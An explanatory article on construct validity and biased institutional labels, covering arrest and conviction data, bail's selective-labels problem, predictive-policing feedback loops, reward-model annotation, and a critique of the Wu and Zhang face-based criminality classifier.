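# When a model predicts a human trait from biased institutional labels: testing construct validity in face-based criminality claims and reward models

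## Traits, labels and construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of anxiety, intelligence and other properties that no instrument measures directly. It applies just as well to machine-learning models whose outputs have names like "recidivism risk" or "quality". Take a classifier that separates photographs of "criminals" from photographs of other people with about 90% accuracy. The accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the label on a photograph, which doesn't establish what the classifier has measured. A disposition to commit crimes may show in the face. Police and courts may treat people with certain faces more harshly, so that faces predict convictions and not crimes. Or the two sets of photographs may have come from different sources, and the classifier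 has learned to tell the sources apart. Any of these could produce the 90%, and a larger set of photographs gathered in the same way would not rule any of them out.

### From trait to score

A *latent trait* is a property of a person that investigators must infer because they cannot observe it directly. The *construct* is that trait as a theory defines it, before anyone decides how to measure it. One word often covers several constructs. "Criminality" may mean a lasting disposition to break the law, the amount of law-breaking a person has done, or a readiness for violence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the paper that set out the idea of construct validity in full, uses aggressiveness as an example. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that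 a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

An *indicator* is an observable variable that someone takes as evidence of a latent trait, such as sweating palms for anxiety or an arrest for criminal conduct. Many indicators in machine learning are *institutional labels*, records that an organization makes for its own purposes and that somebody later uses as training data. For example, police departments record arrests to process suspects and hospitals send bills to get paid, but neither record is designed to measure a trait.

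In the criminal case, many steps separate the trait from the score. A person's disposition to offend, together with opportunity and luck, leads to conduct. Police learn of some of that conduct and arrest some of the people they suspect, and courts convict some of those arrested. A researcher then collects photographs of convicted people and finds other photographs for comparison. The researcher fits a model to predict the label from the photograph, and someone calls the model's output a criminality score. Factors other than the trait can influence the result at every step. A *collection artifact* is a regularity in the data produced by the way examples or labels were gathered. Fitting does not separate artifacts from the trait, because anything that helps predict the label reduces the error.

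Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking from the social sciences into the study of automated decisions. They argue that many of the known harms of automated decision systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it, and that computer scientists tend to miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same. One example is the programs that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The construct was need for care, but the programs predicted the cost of care, which differs between two equally sick patients if one of them has trouble getting to see a doctor.

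A *reward model* is built through a similar chain. Chatbot developers want answers that people like, but nobody can write down a formula for that. So they show a prompt and two candidate answers to an *annotator*, a person paid or recruited to judge model outputs, and ask which answer is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The developers then use the scores to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several drafts. These scores come from records that an organization produced under its own conditions, although people often describe them as a measure of human preference. The organization writes rules about what makes an answer good and pays staff to apply them. It selects those staff by language, location, price or a screening test.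 Its interface may force a choice between two answers when the annotator likes neither. An annotator's choice is therefore an institutional label in the same sense as an arrest, and any of these conditions can influence it in ways unrelated to what people in general prefer.

Test theory carries over to such models with little change. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, explain that a test question corresponds to an input feature and a response to that feature's value, and that scoring a test usually means adding up the item scores, perhaps with weights, as a simple linear model does. Validity is harder to establish for a neural network, however. A psychologist writes a question about lying awake at night in order to measure anxiety, whereas a network picks up a feature only because it predicts the label, so only the label connects the feature to the trait.

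### Reliability and the evidence for validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate unreliability with the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City middle-school teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A value-added model, which uses statistics to infer teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores, rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers hardly change that much in a year, so the score must have reflected something else.

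A score can also be reliable but invalid. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, *m* = *t* + *e*. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches *t*. If every measurement also contains a fixed bias *b*, so that *m* = *t* + *b* + *e*, the mean approaches *t* + *b*, and repeating the measurement doesn't reveal *b*. For example, a man who is 175 cm tall but tells every dating site he is 178 cm gives reliable answers that are 3 cm wrong. The bias may also differ between groups. Toma and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, but men do so more often and by more. A comparison of men's and women's heights based on those profiles will be wrong no matter how many profiles it includes.

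Most trained classifiers return the same output for the same photograph every time, so they pass a test-retest reliability check automatically. Comparing their outputs across several photographs of one person would be a better check. For annotators, the relevant check is whether different people make the same choice, which psychologists call inter-rater reliability. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their framework as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it matters for reward models because the labels are human judgments. However, annotators may agree only because they all read the same guidelines.

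Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for validity. *Face validity*, the crudest, is whether the scores look plausible. *Content validity* is whether the measure covers what the construct includes and nothing else. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. This definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of people who committed no crime.

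*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same trait. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score although her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents all thought she was excellent. Such disagreement is a warning, but agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. As Jacobs and Wallach note, COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that relies on arrests. The correlation would hide the programs' shared flaw.

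A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not agree with measures of different things, or agrees no more than the real relation between those things would lead one to expect. The health-care programs had poor discriminant validity. One program's score reflected access to care as well as need. In the study Jacobs and Wallach draw on, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients this program selected were Black, although the poorer average health of Black Americans would suggest a larger share.

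*Predictive validity* is whether the scores predict other things that the construct ought to predict and that played no part in building the score. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this as well: they compared Black and white patients with similar predicted costs, and found that their health was not similar. Machine-learning researchers may take predictive validity for accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples they kept back from training. Jacobs and Wallach are firm that it is something else, and the point is a large one for the photograph classifier. Held-out photographs carry the same kind of label as the training photographs, from the same sources. Success on them shows that the classifier can predict the label again. (Hypothesis validity, whether the scores bear out substantive theories about the construct, is so close to predictive validity that some traditions merge the two.)

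An outside criterion can also have faults. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the US college entrance test, with students' later grades at three colleges, and found little sign that the test was biased against Black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this result, which looks like bias in Black students' favor, could also occur if the test is biased against them and the grades are even more biased against them.

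Jacobs and Wallach also include *consequential validity*, which concerns what happens when people use the scores. When school districts used value-added scores to make decisions about jobs and resources, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test, which changed the teaching that the scores were supposed to measure.

### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what this evidence supports. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that link it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores fit those laws. In their worked example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.)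 X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its average score is highest for patients with anxiety states, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis and, lowest, psychopathic personalities. It is fairly safe to drop the ambition theory because X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which should be related to ambition.

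The same reasoning can put rough limits on validity. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires creativity, then perhaps 36% or more is relevant, though the test and the puzzle may share some irrelevant ingredient. The rough limits on the relevant share are therefore 36% and 84%.

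Cronbach and Meehl also warn that scores can match groups too closely. They would expect churchgoers and other people to differ on a scale of attitudes to the church, but with some overlap. A question on an intelligence test that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary-school children would be suspect, even though intelligence grows with age. By this standard, near-perfect separation of convicted from unconvicted people counts against a face score as a measure of criminal disposition, because many offenders are never convicted. Such separation would be unsurprising if the score measured where the photographs came from.

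The same paper argues that a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion it was first judged against, which could give a defender of the classifier some support. People first valued thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot to the touch. They came to trust thermometers over touch because observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury expands. A model trained on poor labels might likewise end up better than its labels, but a model trained on convictions needs similar findings from outside the conviction records before anyone can prefer its score to the convictions.

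The second account applies validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this view, arrest data can only be valid or invalid for a particular purpose. The same records might be adequate for forecasting how many cells a county jail will need but poor for ranking people by how dangerous they are.

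Messick describes two ways an interpretation of a test score can fail. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure is too narrow and misses part of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the measure also reflects something outside the construct, as when a history test demands so much reading that it penalizes poor readers who know their history. Arrests as a measure of offending have both defects, since they miss undetected crimes and partly reflect police decisions about where to patrol. Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but harm to a group counts against a test's validity only when it comes from one of these two defects. If the harm comes from an accurate description of a real difference, Messick treats it as a problem for social policy.

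*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turns the same outlook into a method in which the evaluator spells out the interpretation and uses its details to decide what evidence to collect. Kane later applied the method to a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and identified seven assumptions behind that use. Messick reviewed the example and found an assumption that Kane had not examined. The test added all the algebra skills into a single total, which assumes that strength in one skill should make up for weakness in another. The method is always open to such gaps, since an argument addresses only the doubts its author thought of. The same doubt applies to reward models, because when one number sums up an answer, a pleasant tone can make up for a factual error.

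Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues against the older accounts. Suppose a theory holds that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behavior, and an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. The observed relations match the theoretical ones, so Cronbach and Meehl's condition is met. But many things besides intelligence would fit that description, and psychology has no theories precise enough to single one out. The example also uses months in prison as a measure of criminal behavior without comment, which shows how easily an institutional label can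 be used in place of a trait.

Borsboom argues, against Messick, that judging evidence is *validation*, an activity, and that validity is the property this activity tries to establish. On this view, a test either has the property or lacks it, regardless of what anyone has found out. This has an odd result for labels. Criminal conduct exists and surely has some effect on who gets arrested, so arrests are a valid measure of criminal conduct even if police arrest one group far more readily than another for the same acts. Borsboom accepts this result, holding that bias and unreliability affect how well a test measures, while validity concerns only whether it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach hold instead that validity is always a matter of degree. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity*, a later causal account, moves partway toward their view by requiring a sufficiently strong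 causal relation. This version is more useful for institutional labels, because a great many things have some small effect on them.

The causal condition is much harder for the face classifier to meet than for the arrest records. The classifier's score depends only on the photograph, so a criminal disposition can affect the score only by changing something in the picture. Training on a label that the trait partly causes does not establish that the trait changes the picture. The trait must also exist, which matters mainly for reward models. If annotators have no settled preference between two answers, their choices cannot measure one.

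The accounts are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory?*, observe that Cronbach and Meehl and Borsboom's group both treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement, despite their philosophical differences. High accuracy alone would not establish validity under any of the three accounts. They differ most over what to examine next. Borsboom and colleagues say that researchers should spend less effort on how an attribute correlates with other attributes and more on the process by which it affects the scores. For arrest data, that process begins with whether anyone notices the crime and continues through the decisions of victims, patrol officers, prosecutors and judges.

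## How police and courts turn conduct into labels

Most offenses never reach a police database. In 2019, US police heard about only two in five violent crimes, according to the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a representative sample of households about crimes they have suffered. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure to explain why police data alone cannot show how well arrests track violence. Even when the police do learn of an offense, whether it leads to an arrest or a conviction also depends on factors such as where it happened and whether the victim knew the offender.

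### From an act to a record

Someone must first notice the act and report it. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on predictive tools in policing, reviews studies of this step. In 26 large American cities, a 10% rise in police officers per capita was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. After Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighborhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls. Researchers disagree about which victims' crimes go unreported. Isaac cites a study in which non-white victims reported crimes less often, while Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that police hear more often about incidents with Black victims.

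Some offenses, such as marijuana possession, have no victim who might call the police. Officers learn of possession mainly by looking for it, so the number of cases depends on where they go. Isaac reports that after the New York police made minor public offenses a priority in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighborhoods. Public marijuana use surely did not grow twentyfold in that time. Such arrests by officers who patrolled public housing rose from zero to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57.

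Once the police know of an offense, they need a suspect and enough evidence to make an arrest. A victim can name an attacker she knows, and Fogliato and colleagues found fewer arrests for every type of violent crime when the offender was a stranger. Some states require officers to make an arrest when someone reports violence by a partner, while others let officers use their judgment, so whether the same assault leads to an arrest can depend on the state. Officers also sometimes arrest the wrong person.

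Prosecutors then decide whether to file a charge and which one. They drop many cases because a witness will not testify or the evidence is weak. Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, and the two sides often bargain over the offense, so a burglary can enter the record as a trespass. A defendant who cannot afford bail may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, even if the charge is false. Few cases reach a verdict, and those verdicts depend on what evidence the court admits as well as on what happened.

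Record-keeping also selects which cases appear in the data. Police departments have long used the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solve, as a sign of good work. Isaac recounts the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that this gave police reasons to leave complaints unrecorded, to record others only after solving them, and to have an offender take responsibility for unrelated cases as part of a plea bargain. A researcher who downloads the records years later sees only those that courts have not sealed and that clerks have matched to the right person.

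A researcher can use arrests, which come early in this process, or convictions, which come later, but both misclassify some people. Convictions include fewer innocent people than arrests but miss more offenders.

### The label equation

Two rates are enough to describe the combined effect of all these decisions. The *detection rate*, *s*, is the chance that someone with the trait receives the label. The *false-label rate*, *f*, is the chance that someone without the trait receives it. Let *Y* = 1 mean that a person has the label, let *x* stand for the person's recorded features, and let *g* stand for the person's group. If *p* is the chance of having the trait, then

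P(Y=1 | x, g) = s_g(x) p_g(x) + f_g(x) (1 − p_g(x))

The first term covers people who have the trait and get the label, and the second covers people who get the label without having the trait. All three quantities can differ between groups and between people with different features.

Suppose the trait is having committed a certain crime in the past year, whether or not the crime reflects a lasting disposition. Two groups of 10,000 people each contain 1,000 offenders, but the police detect offenders and arrest innocent people twice as often in Group A as in Group B.

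| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 20% |
| False-label rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Offenders with the label | 400 | 200 |
| Innocent people with the label | 90 | 45 |
| All labels | 490 | 245 |
| Share of the group with the label | 4.9% | 2.45% |

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match the frequency of the label, so that 5% of the people given a 5% risk have the label. A model perfectly calibrated to these labels will give Group A an average score of 4.9% and Group B an average of 2.45%, rating Group A as twice as criminal even though the two groups offend at the same rate.

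An investigation of wrongful arrests would not uncover the problem, because 82% of the people with the label are offenders in both groups (400 of 490 in Group A). The groups differ among the people without the label, whom nobody has a reason to investigate. Of these, 6.3% are offenders in Group A (600 of 9,510) and 8.2% in Group B (800 of 9,755).

### Why held-out data cannot reveal the error

The people in the held-out data lived under the same police and courts as those in the training data, so their labels contain the same error. In a large enough test set, about 4.9% of Group A and 2.45% of Group B will have the label, just as the model predicts. A model that gave both groups their true rate of 10% would do badly on this test, because it would predict about twice as many labels as Group A has and four times as many as Group B has. A developer who picks the model with the best test results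 will therefore reject the one that predicts the true crime rates.

A larger sample also wouldn't show which combination of the three unknown quantities produced the 2.45%. It would only estimate that figure more precisely. The test results depend on the features, the groups and the labels, and the unknown quantities affect the labels only through the sum in the equation, so any two combinations with the same sum give the same test results. For example, Group B would also receive 245 labels if it had only about 372 offenders and the police treated it as they treat Group A.

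Fairness audits have the same problem when they use the same labels. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants whom the police had not rearrested, the commercial risk score COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated and that a high score predicted rearrest equally well for both groups. Researchers then proved that a score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Fogliato and colleagues point out that much of this work treats rearrest as a true record of reoffending. In the two-group example the groups offend at the same rate, so the conflict between the standards would come entirely from the labels. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, describes COMPAS as unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased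 as a measure of reoffense.

The claim that risk tools are objective often relies on the same substitution of arrest records for conduct. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), rearrest tools are usually called objective because they give the same score to two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. But those two people may have behaved differently if the police were more likely to catch one of them. Adjusting a model to treat groups alike on a faulty label may do little to make it treat them alike on the trait itself. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues made this kind of adjustment to a model that used medical cost as a label for health, and the racial gap in chronic illness at a given score shrank only slightly.

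Label error can mislead developers into making a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, simulated people whose arrests depended on their behavior and on how heavily the police patrolled their neighborhood. One model used past arrests to predict future arrests, and another used past arrests and neighborhood. The second model always predicted arrests better, but it predicted behavior worse when neighborhood had little effect on behavior. In that case, if two people have three arrests each, the one from the more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offenses. That person is likely to commit fewer in future too, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore raises their score when it should lower it.

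Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, in models where the added feature has a linear effect, leaving it out improves predictions of the trait if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with more labels but less of the trait, or with fewer labels but more of the trait. Leaving it out also helps if the feature is unrelated to the trait. If the labels differ from the trait only by random noise, extra features generally help. The researchers also tried the comparison on 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, using real rearrests but simulated offending, because no one had a record of the actual offending. Whether location helped depended on how they assumed it was related to offending. A developer with only arrest data also has to assume how the two are related, and cannot test that assumption.

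### Arrests compared with other sources

Evidence about detection rates has to come from outside the arrest records. One source is the victimization survey, which asks victims to describe their attackers and does not depend on the police. For the four types of violent crime that both the survey and police statistics cover, the racial makeup of the offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that arrests for violence come close to a racially unbiased measure of who commits it. This is a serious objection to explaining the racial gap in violent-crime arrests mainly by police choices about whom to arrest.

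But a match in the national average can hide large differences between places and crimes. Fogliato and colleagues looked for these in the FBI's incident-based reporting system, to which police agencies send details of the crimes they know about and whether each led to an arrest. The study covered the years 2007 to 2016 in 16 states and was limited to incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. That left about 3.5 million incidents, most of them simple assaults. The police made an arrest in the following shares of incidents:

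| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Arrests were more common when the offender was white. Most of the gap came from differences between cities. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

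Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places where more of the offenders are Black. The police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Both may be true, and the data do not include enough about cooperation to tell. Differences in recording practices could also explain part of the variation.

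The study also used regression to compare incidents with similar characteristics. For assaults and robbery, white offenders remained somewhat more likely to face arrest, but the gap for assaults was tiny. The estimated effect of race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, when the researchers changed the mix of incidents. For rapes and simple assaults with Black victims, for example, Black offenders were more likely to face arrest. When earlier studies reported one number for the effect of race, that number may therefore have depended on their particular mix of crimes.

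Arrests for violence are thus a better label than arrests for drugs, but the chance that a violent crime leads to an arrest still varies by place and offense. A risk tool trained on Tennessee rearrests would tend to underestimate the danger from people in Memphis, where an assault is half as likely to lead to an arrest. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a tool could also rate someone likely to commit rape as safer than someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault. These findings cover only the step from recorded crime to arrest, so they leave out unreported crimes, and some of the arrests may be of the wrong person.

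Arrest rates per incident also differ from the detection rate in the label equation, which is measured per person. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of offenders who commit more than 100 crimes a year and run a low risk of arrest for each. If that risk were 2%, independently for each crime, someone who committed 100 crimes in a year would have an 87% chance of at least one arrest. Arrest records may therefore identify frequent offenders fairly well while giving little information about how many crimes each one committed.

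Police records look much worse for drugs. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records from Oakland, California, with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US public-health survey. The survey could not map drug use street by street, so they built a synthetic population matching the city's demographics and used the survey to estimate how many of these simulated residents used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

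Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a page from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession. This only partly answers the objection, because the other incidents include drug selling, which may really be concentrated in a few places and which a count of users does not measure. The estimates would also miss a neighborhood whose residents use more drugs than similar people elsewhere in the country. Neither flaw seems large enough to produce a 200-fold difference. The study is good evidence that Oakland's records did not track drug use, but weaker evidence about drug selling.

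### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the cases so far, everyone either had a label or lacked one, rightly or wrongly. With bail decisions, some people have no outcome to label. After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. Risk tools predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, but a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date and has little chance to commit a new crime. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *the selective labels problem*: the outcomes researchers can see depend on the decisions they want to evaluate.

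Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the data. The judge, who can also see how they behave in court, releases 60 of them, and six fail to return. Of the 40 the judge detains, 16 would have failed to return. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10%, although the true figure for all 100 is 22%. Nobody can correct this estimate from the data, which are consistent with any rate from 6%, if none of the 40 would have failed to return, to 46%, if all of them would have. The underestimate is largest when judges are good at predicting who will fail to return, because they then detain the people who would have raised the estimate.

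When a judge sets a bail amount, release depends on whether the defendant can pay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how such past bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict.

The missing outcomes can be filled in, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) stresses that every method relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, release is unrelated to the outcome and everyone has some real chance of release. The first assumption fails when judges act on relevant details they notice in court that are not in the recorded features. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues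 that the second also fails, since some defendants are not eligible for bail, and proposes using the experts' knowledge to fill in some of the missing outcomes. That can help where the experts are right, but it also puts their mistakes into the training data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid filling in missing outcomes by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the ten whom the model rates riskiest. They then compare failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the strict judge's 80. This method, called *contraction*, is fair only if both judges receive similar defendants. It also doesn't test the model on the ten people whom the lenient judge kept in jail, some of whom the model might have released.

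*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which judges receive a model's advice in a randomly chosen group of cases. Random assignment means that the cases with and without advice contain about the same share of defendants who would fail if released. If fewer released defendants fail in one group, the judges must have detained more of the people who would have failed. Researchers can therefore work out whether judges make fewer errors with the advice or without it, even though they never see what the detained defendants would have done. For a model that decides alone, researchers can only put limits on the error rate, and the limits get wider as the model recommends releasing more of the people whom judges detained.

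Selection can also differ by race. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate how often white and Black defendants would commit pretrial misconduct if all were released. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A model trained on released defendants in New York would therefore learn from white and Black defendants who were selected differently. Correcting for this selection would still leave the label error, because a recorded "new crime" is usually a new arrest.

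### When predictions steer the police

A model can also change the labels that later models learn from. *Predictive policing* programs forecast where crimes will occur so police can send patrols there. Patrols find some crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and these go into the data for the next forecast.

In a hypothetical city, two districts, East and West, have equal amounts of crime, but by chance police have recorded 60 crimes in East and 40 in West. Each day the department sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, where the patrol finds and records one crime. After 100 days the records show 160 crimes in East and still 40 in West, because the patrol has never visited West. Calls from residents weaken the effect. If residents of each district also report one crime every two days, the totals are 210 and 90, a ratio of 2.3 rather than 4, but still higher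 than the initial 1.5.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) proved that, in a mathematical model of predictive policing, a feedback loop can keep sending patrols back to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rate. They also found that residents' reports reduce the problem but don't remove it. Their remedy changes only the forecasting program's input, in effect giving less weight to crimes that officers found where the program was already likely to send them. In their model, this lets the program learn the true crime rates. The remedy requires departments to record which crimes patrols found and which ones residents reported.

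Lum and Isaac tested the loop on Oakland's drug records, using an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of such software. With the original records, the program would have targeted Black residents for extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that each patrol would raise recorded crime in its area by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the program day by day. The predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest of the city kept widening. As Lum notes on the HRDAG page, this result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, since the loop would distort even data that were accurate to begin with. The result does depend on the 20% increase, which the study did not measure.

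The neighborhoods most affected by this bias may vary from city to city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated several systems with data from Baltimore and again found that feedback concentrated the police in a few areas. Unlike in Oakland, the bias was not specifically against Black neighborhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, which sends patrols to places with many past crimes, but in most scenarios its bias grew faster. The ranking of the systems also depended on how long the simulation ran, so a city could choose the wrong one after a short trial.

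The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders, in their own research in Los Angeles, found that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is useful evidence that the software did not make matters worse there. But police analysts often work from the same crime records as the software, so the two sets of forecasts could agree and both be wrong about where crime occurs.

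## Classifiers that claim to read criminality from faces

A model trained on convictions inherits the errors of the courts, whatever its inputs. A classifier that works from photographs has a further problem, because the pictures of people without convictions usually come from a different source. A version of this problem predates computers. In the 19th century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso examined hundreds of criminals and concluded that they were born with distinctive jaws, foreheads and ears. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) attributes the eventual rejection of his theory to the lack of a valid control group of otherwise comparable non-criminals. The control groups in modern studies have much the same weakness, although these studies measure faces far more precisely.

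### Identity photographs from China

Wu and Zhang (2016) started the modern debate with *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. They collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars, and divided them into 730 "criminals" and 1,126 "non-criminals".

Of the 730 men, 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the national and provincial police had published. Photographs of the other 400 came from one city's police department under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang describe the whole group as convicted, although a wanted suspect may never have stood trial. They also count 235 men who committed violent crimes and a "remaining" 536 who committed non-violent ones. These add up to 771, which is 41 too many, possibly because some men were counted twice. Readers therefore cannot tell exactly what the label meant for each photograph.

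A program collected the photos of non-criminals from the web. Their jobs ranged from waiter and truck driver to lawyer and professor, and about half had university degrees.

To make the pictures alike, Wu and Zhang cropped each one to the face and upper neck, reduced it to 80 by 80 pixels, and discarded the color. They then adjusted the brightness so that every picture had the same overall mix of light and dark, and filtered out traces of image compression. These steps removed clothing, background, skin color and many differences in lighting.

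Wu and Zhang tested four kinds of classifier. Three of them (logistic regression, nearest neighbors and a support vector machine) use measurements extracted from the photograph. Wu and Zhang tested each of these on the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, on each of two other numerical descriptions of the face, and on all three combined. The fourth, a convolutional neural network, learns directly from the pixels. For each of the 13 combinations of classifier and input, they split the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, until every part had served as the test. They repeated this ten times.

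The neural network had the highest accuracy, at 89.51%. The support vector machine reached 88.98% using all the measurements together. Labeling every man a non-criminal would have been 60.7% accurate, since 1,126 of the 1,856 were in that class, so the classifiers had certainly found some difference between the two classes in the data.

Wu and Zhang reasoned that low accuracy would refute the idea that faces reveal character, and they took the high accuracy as evidence that the idea was valid. Only the first inference holds, because a classifier could separate the two sets of pictures for many other reasons.

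### What the controls rule out

Wu and Zhang expected skepticism and ran several checks. In the first, they randomly labeled the photographs "criminal" or "non-criminal" and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They got similar results when they shuffled labels among the criminals alone or the non-criminals alone, and with new sets of 1,500 pictures of Chinese women, white men and white women.

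This check addresses *overfitting*, in which a classifier memorizes accidental details of its training examples. A classifier that could find a spurious pattern in any small set of faces would have found one in the randomly labeled sets too. Wu and Zhang conclude that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two original sets can explain the jump from 48% to nearly 90%. They are right if this means that the two sets of photographs differ. But the random labels are unrelated to both the source of a photograph and whether the man in it is a criminal, so a classifier that had learned only to tell web portraits from police-supplied photographs would also score about 90% on the real labels and 50% on the random ones.

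Of the criminal photographs, 330 came from published wanted notices and 400 from a city police department. Wu and Zhang could have run a sharper test by training a classifier to tell these two groups apart, but they report no such test. High accuracy would have been a warning that the source of a picture was easy to detect.

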